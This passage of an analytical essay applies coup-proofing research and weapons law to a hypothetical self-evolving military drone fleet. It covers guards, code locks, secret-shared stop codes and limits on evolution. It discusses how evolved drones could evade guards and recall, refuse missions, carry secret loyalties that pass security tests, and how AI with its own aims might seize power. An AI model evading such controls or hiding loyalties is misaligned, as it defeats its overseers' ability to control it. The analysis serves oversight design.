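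James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) examines how the rulers of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia protected themselves against coups. They gave sensitive commands to relatives and members of trusted groups. They also built a second armed force alongside the regular army, and set up several security agencies that watched the military and one another. The second force could be much smaller than the army, because it only had to be strong enough at the places plotters would need to seize.

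Counterbalancing means keeping a second force able to stop the first. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) tested whether it works, using data on many countries' security forces over time and sixteen case studies. She found that it makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but is not associated with fewer attempts. Creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. According to a summary of one of her conference papers in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*, counterbalancing often provokes the coups it is meant to prevent.

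Dividing the forces may still be worth doing. Suppose a ruler faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed. His yearly risk of losing power is 2%. A new guard force doubles the chance of an attempt for one year but permanently cuts the success rate to 30%. His risk rises to 2.4% in the first year, then falls to 1.2%. Over five years it comes to about 7%, compared with nearly 10% without the guard. These rates are invented, and a large enough backlash would outweigh the guard's benefit. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) asks how dictators manage to divide their forces despite the danger of retaliation, and builds on research that finds timing essential.

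Coup-proofing also makes armies worse at fighting. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq during their war in the 1980s. Rulers who fear coups tend to promote officers for loyalty, limit realistic training, concentrate decisions at the top and discourage units from talking to one another. Armies run this way struggle with complex operations. Iraq relaxed some of these practices late in its war with Iran, and the units affected fought much better.

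### Where robots differ from soldiers

These studies are about people, and some of their findings may not carry over to robots. According to De Bruin, counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, and much less by making it hard for forces to coordinate. But whether a guard drone fires on a disobedient one depends on its program and on whether it recognises the target, not on whether it has a reason to resist.

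The drones probably wouldn't cause the same backlash either, since a drone cannot resent a rival force. But the human officers who command the fleet might react much as other officers have if a government created a guard force to watch them and gave it part of their budget.

Robots are also more alike than soldiers. A plot might need all ten of an army's units, each with a 30% chance of joining. If the units decide independently, the chance that all ten join is about six in a million. If they are drones running the same program, they will tend to behave alike, and the chance is close to 30%. Disagreement among soldiers gives human armies a good deal of protection against such plots, which a standardised fleet would lack. An evolving fleet is more varied than a standardised one, but selection may spread the same fault through most of it.

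Finally, the factory would automatically copy a drone's disobedience into the next batch, whereas in a human army, a general who plots against the government has to persuade each new group of recruits.

### Separate lineages

An army could divide its fleet into two lineages with separate factories and no shared design files, so that a harmful mutation in one could not spread to the other. This is a version of Quinlivan's overlapping agencies. It would work best against rare accidents, because the same accident is unlikely to happen in both lineages.

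Keeping two separate lineages would work less well against faults that selection favours. If both factories copy whichever drones return, and both lineages face the same air defences, each may independently evolve weak receivers. The factories would need different copying rules as well as different files. One might copy drones with confirmed strikes, and the other drones that complete supply runs.

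Separation has a drawback like the one Talmadge found, because the two halves of the fleet cannot learn from each other. If the enemy jammed the fleet's main radio band, as in the earlier example, and only one lineage had drones on another band, the other lineage would lose an extra 150 of its 500 drones every cycle until people intervened. Engineers could test the radio setting and copy it to the other lineage by hand. This would keep most of the separation, but the adaptation would spread only as fast as the engineers could test and copy it.

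Telling each lineage to police the other would be a mistake if both evolve. The drones that survived the resulting clashes would be the ones best at fighting their own side, and the factories would copy them.

### Withheld ammunition and fuel

Rationing ammunition limits the harm that drones can do before anyone reacts. Fifty faulty drones with six munitions each can make 300 wrongful attacks, but with two each they can make only 100. But obedient drones then have to return to rearm three times as often. Unlike withholding the scarce ingredients needed to build new drones, rationing works on the drones already in service.

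A drone can fly only as far as its battery charge allows. Ground crews could charge each battery for the planned mission plus a small reserve, so that a drone could reach the front but not the nearest city. They would need to check the limit regularly, because it gives an advantage to drones that use less energy. If each cycle of selection extended the fleet's range by 2%, a charge that at first lasted 20 km would last 40 km after 35 cycles.

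Both controls work only as long as people do the loading. With a human crew at every depot, an uncontrolled fleet soon runs out of ammunition and power. But armies want to spare people from supply work near the front, as Ukraine does by using ground robots. Using robots to carry supplies to soldiers doesn't weaken the controls, but using them to rearm and recharge other robots would. An army could compromise by letting robots make the deliveries while people kept the keys to a few depots well behind the front.

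### Codes like those on nuclear weapons

The United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links in the 1960s. These locks prevent a weapon from working until somebody enters the correct code, so a thief or a disloyal crew cannot use it. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver calls the underlying conflict the "always/never" dilemma, because the weapons must always work when leaders authorise them and never otherwise.

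A drone's munitions could have similar locks. These are best placed inside the munition, because people design it and it does not evolve. The crew would enter a code before each mission, and the munition would not work without it. Unlike permission that expires in flight, this requires no radio link, but the operators cannot change their decision after take-off.

The codes have to be long, because a fleet can try many at once. If every munition used the same six-digit code, 1,000 drones that each tried a different one every second would get through all the possibilities in about 17 minutes. With twenty digits, the search would take about three billion years. Crews are more likely than guessing to make the locks fail, because under fire they would want to enter codes in advance or leave munitions unlocked. The army would have to decide how many unlocked munitions it could tolerate. Locks also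 add to the price, which matters much more for a grenade than for a nuclear warhead.

### A guard force that does not evolve

A guard force for an evolving fleet might consist of anti-drone guns, nets and interceptors around the factory, the depots and headquarters. As in Quinlivan's account, it would only have to hold the places the fleet depends on, not defeat the whole fleet. Fixed designs would make the guard easier to test and trust. By the same logic as coup-proofing, the army should build it before the fleet becomes strong.

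The fleet would improve while the guard stayed the same. Suppose the guard can shoot down 80% of attacking drones at first. Its guns resemble the enemy's, so drones that learn to evade the enemy also get better at evading the guard, and its success rate falls by a twentieth of its current value each cycle. After 14 cycles it would shoot down only 39%.

Two precautions would slow this decline. The guard could rely on methods that drones never face in combat, such as steel doors, nets and control of the charging stations. The factory could also copy only drones that had never escaped the guard. The guard's guns would then put no pressure on the fleet to evolve, because neither the drones they hit nor those they missed would have descendants. Engineers would still need to upgrade the guard from time to time and test it against the latest drones.

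If the guard could evolve too, the army would need another guard to watch it, for the same reasons. Human armies have had this problem. Iraq's Republican Guard protected the regime from the regular army, and Saddam Hussein later added a Special Republican Guard. In Syria, President Hafez al-Assad's brother commanded one of the regime's protective forces and in 1984 sent it into Damascus to challenge him.

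The chain of guards ends only with one that does not evolve and that the operators control by other means. Every layer above the fleet adds cost and can fail, so it makes sense to stop at the first layer. Human commanders of a fixed guard may still be disloyal, but governments have some experience handling that problem through laws, courts and elections.

### When the enemy has the off switch

An enemy could use any means of disabling a fleet against its owner. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that governments could require robots to carry receivers for a safe-shutdown signal. This is sensible for civilian robots, but an enemy who learned an army's signal could ground the army's drones an hour before an attack. Vermeer and colleagues would also prohibit wireless connections except from authorised controllers, and allow software updates only over a cable at an approved charging station. Those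 measures would make a takeover harder, but they would not stop someone from using a stolen code.

Giving each group of 50 drones its own code would limit the damage from a single theft. An army can also divide a code among several people through secret sharing. Headquarters chooses a straight line whose height at zero is the code, and gives each of three officers a different point on it. Any two officers can work out the line and the code from their points, but one officer alone cannot, because a single point fits every possible code.

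Suppose the enemy has a 10% chance of stealing any one officer's share of the secret, and each officer has a 10% chance of being unreachable when needed. If one officer holds the whole secret, both risks are 10%. If any two of three officers' shares are enough, the chance that the enemy steals at least two is about 2.8%, and so is the chance that the army cannot reach two officers. This assumes the events are independent, so the officers should not work in the same building.

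Requiring two people suits the codes that arm weapons better than it suits a stop signal, because faulty drones keep firing while one officer finds another. If each of three officers held the complete stop code, any of them could act at once, but the enemy's chance of stealing it would rise to about 27%. An army might let any one officer stop the fleet for ten minutes and require two to keep it grounded. An enemy who stole one officer's code could then stop the fleet for ten minutes at a time, until the army replaced the code.

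### Robots that obey too few people

Robots that obey perfectly pose a different danger from the disobedient ones discussed so far. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe it in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, and soldiers can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. A leader with an army of obedient robots would need hardly anyone's cooperation.

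Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could make coups easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The people who build AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few officials could gain exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

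Most of their remedies spread control more widely. They say AI developers should set and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, check the systems for secret loyalties, and share access to the most capable ones with several institutions. Governments should adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Their arguments concern AI in general and are based on what it might soon be able to do, and no such coup has happened.

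For an evolving fleet, some design choices help with both dangers, while others reduce one and increase the other:

| Design choice | Effect on disobedience | Effect on coups |
|---|---|---|
| Robots follow every correctly signed order | Reduces it | Makes a coup easier for whoever holds the key |
| Very few people hold the codes | Makes theft less likely | Leaves fewer people to win over |
| Robots refuse unlawful orders | Makes faults harder to recognise | Makes a coup harder |
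| People load the weapons | Limits the damage | Gives people a chance to refuse |
| Separate lineages under separate commands | Limits the spread of a fault | Forces plotters to win over more commands |

The two dangers conflict most over refusal. If drones may reject some orders, inspectors who see one turn back have to work out whether it was applying the rule or avoiding danger. Selection would also favour broader refusal rules over time, because a drone that refuses more missions is more likely to survive.

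A narrower rule in fixed hardware would cause less trouble. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots could carry receivers that make them keep away from sites with a warning transmitter, such as oil refineries. An army could put transmitters at parliament, the courts and the main broadcasting stations, and build the receiver into the weapon's lock so that the weapon could not fire nearby. Each signal would need a digital signature and the location it protected, or an enemy could record it and replay it beside its own tanks. An institution outside the military should control the transmitters, since officers plotting a coup would otherwise begin by switching them off.

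Error correction and signatures protect a program from change, so they would also preserve a secret loyalty that somebody had put in the file. Without these protections, evolution would eventually break a hidden instruction that did nothing to help drones survive, but slowly. Operators who want to freeze part of a program should therefore have independent experts examine that part before anyone signs it.

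The two dangers can also reinforce each other. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with aims of their own to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. The argument applies to less capable machines too. If a general replaced his depot crews with robots so that nobody could refuse to arm his drones, he would have no one left to cut off the drones' ammunition if they stopped obeying him.

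## Laws and military rules on weapons that change themselves

No treaty stops an army from replacing its depot crews with robots, or a factory from copying the drones that return from missions. The law of war still requires armies that use those drones to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that existing law covers autonomous weapons. But most procedures for applying that law assume that a weapon stays the same after approval.

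### What a legal review certifies

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but its military reviews weapons under its own rules. No state has to publish the results of its reviews.

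A single legal review works well for a rifle, because later rifles are much like the one the lawyers examined, but an evolving drone can change after the review. Suppose the lawyers approve a drone that calls off one attack in ten because civilians are too close, and the factory then copies only drones with a confirmed strike. A variant that never calls off an attack leaves $1/0.9\approx1.11$ times as many descendants. If this variant makes up 1% of the fleet at the start, it makes up half after about 44 cycles, or six weeks at one cycle a day. The lawyers' finding is then wrong for half of the approved drone's descendants.

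The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the law of war, published a guide to these reviews in 2006. The guide extends the duty to review to weapons that change after passing. Taken literally, this would require a new review for every mutated drone. States could review only the changes that matter, but nobody knows in advance which ones those are, since a new wing that looks harmless to a lawyer might drain the battery.

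Reviewers could examine the copying rule as well as the drone. The rule stays fixed, and a lawyer can see that copying only drones with confirmed strikes penalises any drone that holds fire to spare civilians. Reviewing the rule would catch the worst incentives before the first flight, though it could not predict which variants would appear. Reviewers could also approve a limited set of designs in advance and treat anything outside the set as a new weapon.

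### Directive 3000.09

American rules cover changes in more detail. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, but this does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop the attack or get an operator's input. Operators must also have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions.

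The directive requires approval from three senior officials before formal development of most autonomous weapons, and from three before the military fields them. A modified version needs new approval at both stages if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The comparison is with the approved version rather than the immediate parent, so a series of small changes can add up to a substantial one. But the directive doesn't define "substantially", and someone has to notice when the fleet has changed that much. A new kind of jamming could also count as a new countermeasure. Because the fleet evolves in response to the enemy's new countermeasures, it might need new approval all the time.

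Separate Department of Defense rules require appropriate testing of any change made after a weapon's first operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers look for new "operating states", which in a drone might be searching, attacking and returning. The Pentagon's test director can order extra tests for each new or revised state. If the possible transitions between states change, the whole weapon may need to be retested.

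These rules suit a software update that arrives twice a year. They would work less well on a drone that gives radar warnings too much weight. Such a drone turns for home sooner than its ancestors, but it has the same states and moves between them in the same order, so a tester who looked only for new states would miss the change. The general duty to test any change does cover this drone, but in a factory that makes 1,000 slightly different drones a cycle, that duty means testing every drone.

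Several parts of an evolving force would escape some or all of the directive:

- It excludes cyber weapons, so it would not apply to ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned self-copying software.
- It also excludes unarmed machines. An army could evolve a control program on reconnaissance drones for a year and face the directive only when it moved the program into armed ones.
- Weapons that defend bases against incoming drones under an operator's supervision need no senior approval, though they still need testing. An evolving guard force could qualify.
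- In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews. Wars produce such cases, and war is also when the fleet would evolve fastest.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, and said it had changed little from the 2012 version. This criticism seems too harsh for the rules on evolving weapons. The directive requires monitoring after fielding and analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and both would help a great deal if they were done as fast as the factory produces new versions.

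The United States promoted similar rules abroad in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. More than fifty governments have endorsed the declaration, though not China or Russia, and it is not legally binding. Under one clause, states should make sure, for instance by monitoring, that critical safety features have not been degraded in military AI that learns by itself or updates continuously. Another calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. A drone lineage that lost its ability to receive recall orders would clearly fail to meet these clauses, but one that only became timid would probably not count as a failure, since timidity does not degrade a safety feature.

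### The 2026 revision and the Senate bill

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, his memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No public account describes a revised text, so it is unclear whether the rules on modified weapons and retesting are still in place.

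The memorandum gives conflicting indications of what the revision will contain. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a demand for systems that "respect the chain of command". But the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up adoption. It also directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system or prevent its use. That would rule out controlling reproduction by having a private supplier hold the signing key or make the one chip that every drone needs, so the army would have to hold the key itself.

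Other Pentagon documents from 2026 point towards more autonomy and faster approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine revised in April that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* covers a September memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on weapons that shoot down drones. Under the memo, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, and no service may repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected copy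 followed in November, so these details may have changed.

Ten days is quick for a legal review, but a fleet evolving by one generation a day would by then be ten generations past the drones under review. If disobedience had the usual 10% advantage per generation, the odds that a drone was disobedient would have risen by a factor of 2.6 in that time.

Congress may write firmer rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill. Autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The text would turn the directive's review process into law and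 create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The register might be the most useful part for an evolving force, because forty entries about drones from the same family turning back early would show a pattern that a single entry could not. The demand for records of targeting logic is harder to meet. An evolved program can record its sensor readings and its decision, but it may have no logic that a person could follow, because no person designed it. The committee also gives the Pentagon's test office a large role, though the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

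None of it is law yet. A Senate vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days later, the House of Representatives passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. The two chambers still have to agree on a common text and send it to the president. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, was still urging Congress to put robust safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

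### China's definition of "evolution"

China is unusual in naming evolution as a mark of an unacceptable weapon. It did so in a 2018 position paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The paper listed five characteristics, quoted by Lawfare, an American legal publication. Another of the five is "impossibility for termination", meaning that "once started there is no way to terminate the device".

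China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats the list with small changes and proposes a legal ban on weapons that have all five:

| Characteristic | China's meaning | The drone factory's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Only when out of radio contact |
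| Impossibility for termination | Nobody can stop it once it starts | No, except for drones with faulty receivers |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills whatever the conditions or targets | No |
| Evolution | Learns from its surroundings and exceeds human expectations | Doubtful |

The fleet would therefore escape the ban, because one working stop button is enough to exempt any weapon. It is hard to see why an army would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since nobody could aim it or call it back, so a state would lose almost nothing by giving up such weapons. Lawfare likewise observed that the 2018 definition was very narrow.

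"Evolution" in these papers also means something different from evolution in a population. The 2022 version describes a device that learns and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a degree exceeding human expectations". The fleet from the factory changes even though no individual drone learns. The standard of human expectations is also weak, because no drone could exceed the expectations of a government that had announced beforehand that it expected its drones to become capable of anything.

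A weapon can also fall between China's two categories. An "acceptable" system is one that people can suspend at any time. A drone that misses recall orders fails that test, but if it picks its targets carefully, it isn't "unacceptable" either, because it lacks at least one of the five characteristics of an unacceptable system. China invites more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. A test of whether a system can form a lineage, like the one Rana and Singh propose, would be a better start than a test of whether it surprises people.

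The proposed ban might not stop anyone from developing such weapons. In 2018 China's delegation said it wanted a ban only on use, according to the Center for a New American Security's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). On the same day, the Chinese air force gave details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The 2022 paper's model is the protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits using and transferring the lasers but not developing them.

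### The UN talks after the 2026 review conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, without deciding its legal status. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

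About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters' reporting. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had formally proposed negotiations, and Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than the diplomacy. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one government can block a new rule.

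The United States and Russia have argued for years that existing law is adequate if armies apply it properly. China argued in its 2022 paper that states should "prohibit the unacceptable parts and regulate the acceptable parts", and that each country should decide its own measures for the weapons it keeps. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control.

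The Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that are unpredictable. Its 2021 position defines a weapon as unpredictable if its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. Of the main proposals, the ban on unpredictable weapons would come closest to covering an evolving fleet, because it would apply no matter how a weapon became unpredictable. It would also cover many weapons that do not evolve, since people often cannot explain what a trained neural network does either.

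This proposal is difficult to apply over time, because a fleet may be quite predictable in the week after its tests and much less so by the 48th cycle. A government could truthfully say that it understood the current generation, so a ban would have to specify how far ahead that understanding should reach. The experts could settle this by 2028, but their mandate doesn't require them to consider evolution.

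### Banning evolution in weapons

If governments wanted a rule on evolving weapons, a ban would be the simplest. It could define evolution as copying with heritable variation, in which some variants are copied more than others. That definition would outlaw the drone factory but leave Ukraine's procurement legal, because engineers design each change there.

Inspectors could look for drones whose programs differ from a declared version. If a tenth of the fleet differed, a random sample of 30 drones would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. But a state that expected inspectors could reload the declared program onto every drone the night before. Evolved bodies would be harder to disguise, but a military is more likely to evolve software. In a war, the enemy could study wrecks instead. Random mutation leaves many small, useless differences between programs, whereas engineers usually change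 a program for a reason, so finding such differences across many wrecks would be fairly good evidence that the software had evolved, though only after the drones had been used.

A state gains less by cheating when engineers everywhere are faster. In the earlier jamming example, a state with an illegally evolving fleet would lose about 2,200 fewer drones than one that obeyed the ban if engineers needed ten cycles to find the cause, but 190 more if they needed two. Investing in fast engineers would therefore help a state that wanted the ban to last. Unlike most treaty violations, cheating on this ban also endangers the state's own soldiers, because they are the people nearest to any drones that disobey.

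### Evolution in simulation, with human approval

A less drastic rule would let evolution run in simulation, as nearly all of the laboratory work does, and require a person to approve each design before the factory builds it. Existing law fits this arrangement best because each approved design is a separate weapon that stays the same, so an Article 36 review would apply to the weapon actually used. The Pentagon already has a similar rule for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September, that requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

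States could verify part of this without revealing their designs. Before releasing a design, a government would hand over a digital fingerprint of the file. An inspector could later compute the fingerprint of a drone's program and check whether it matched one the government had handed over. The inspector would need a reading device that both sides trusted, and governments might well refuse to let one near their weapons.

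A match would prove that the government had registered the design. It would not prove that an officer had studied the design for more than 29 seconds, or that it came from a simulator, because a state could evolve its drones in combat and register the most successful designs afterwards. A compulsory wait of 30 days between registration and first use would remove most of the benefit of doing this, because the designs would be a month out of date when they reached the front. However, the wait would also delay designs that did come from a simulator.

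A state that breaks the rule mainly gains time. Commanders will see that if they lose 300 drones a day to jamming, they will lose 3,000 during a ten-day review. Reviews would have to be fast for states to keep following the rule in wartime. Even a state that followed it would sometimes field drones that worked well only in simulation, a problem known as the reality gap.

### Bounded change in the field

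The most permissive of these rules would let drones evolve in service within declared limits. Feng and colleagues' adaptation budgets are one version, but a list of permitted settings would be easier to check. With such a list, the government would freeze most of the program, including the parts that handle orders and protect civilians, and name a few settings that could vary, such as altitude, speed and radio band.

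The number of settings that can change determines whether anyone can review all the possible combinations. Five settings with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and a computer running 1,000 simulations a second can try every one in under two minutes. One simulation of each combination would not show how it behaves in every situation, but the computer could repeat the whole test a thousand times in little more than a day. With twelve settings, trying each combination once would take about 32 years. If the list of settings is short, lawyers can review the entire range before the first drone flies, and every descendant will have a combination they reviewed.

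Reviewers should expect the fleet's settings to end up at the edge of whatever range they allow. If sensitivity to radar can vary between 1 and 10 and more sensitive drones return more often, most of the fleet will eventually be at 10. The range is safe only if every value in it would be acceptable for the whole fleet to share.

Inspectors would check the fingerprint of the frozen part and read the settings. As with a ban, a state could return the settings to legal values before the inspectors arrived, and in wartime no state would let them in. A state would gain less by cheating on this rule than on a ban, since its drones could already adapt legally to most of what the enemy does. But cheating would also take less effort, because the state would already own an evolving factory, which it would have to build first under a ban, and could remove the limits in an afternoon.
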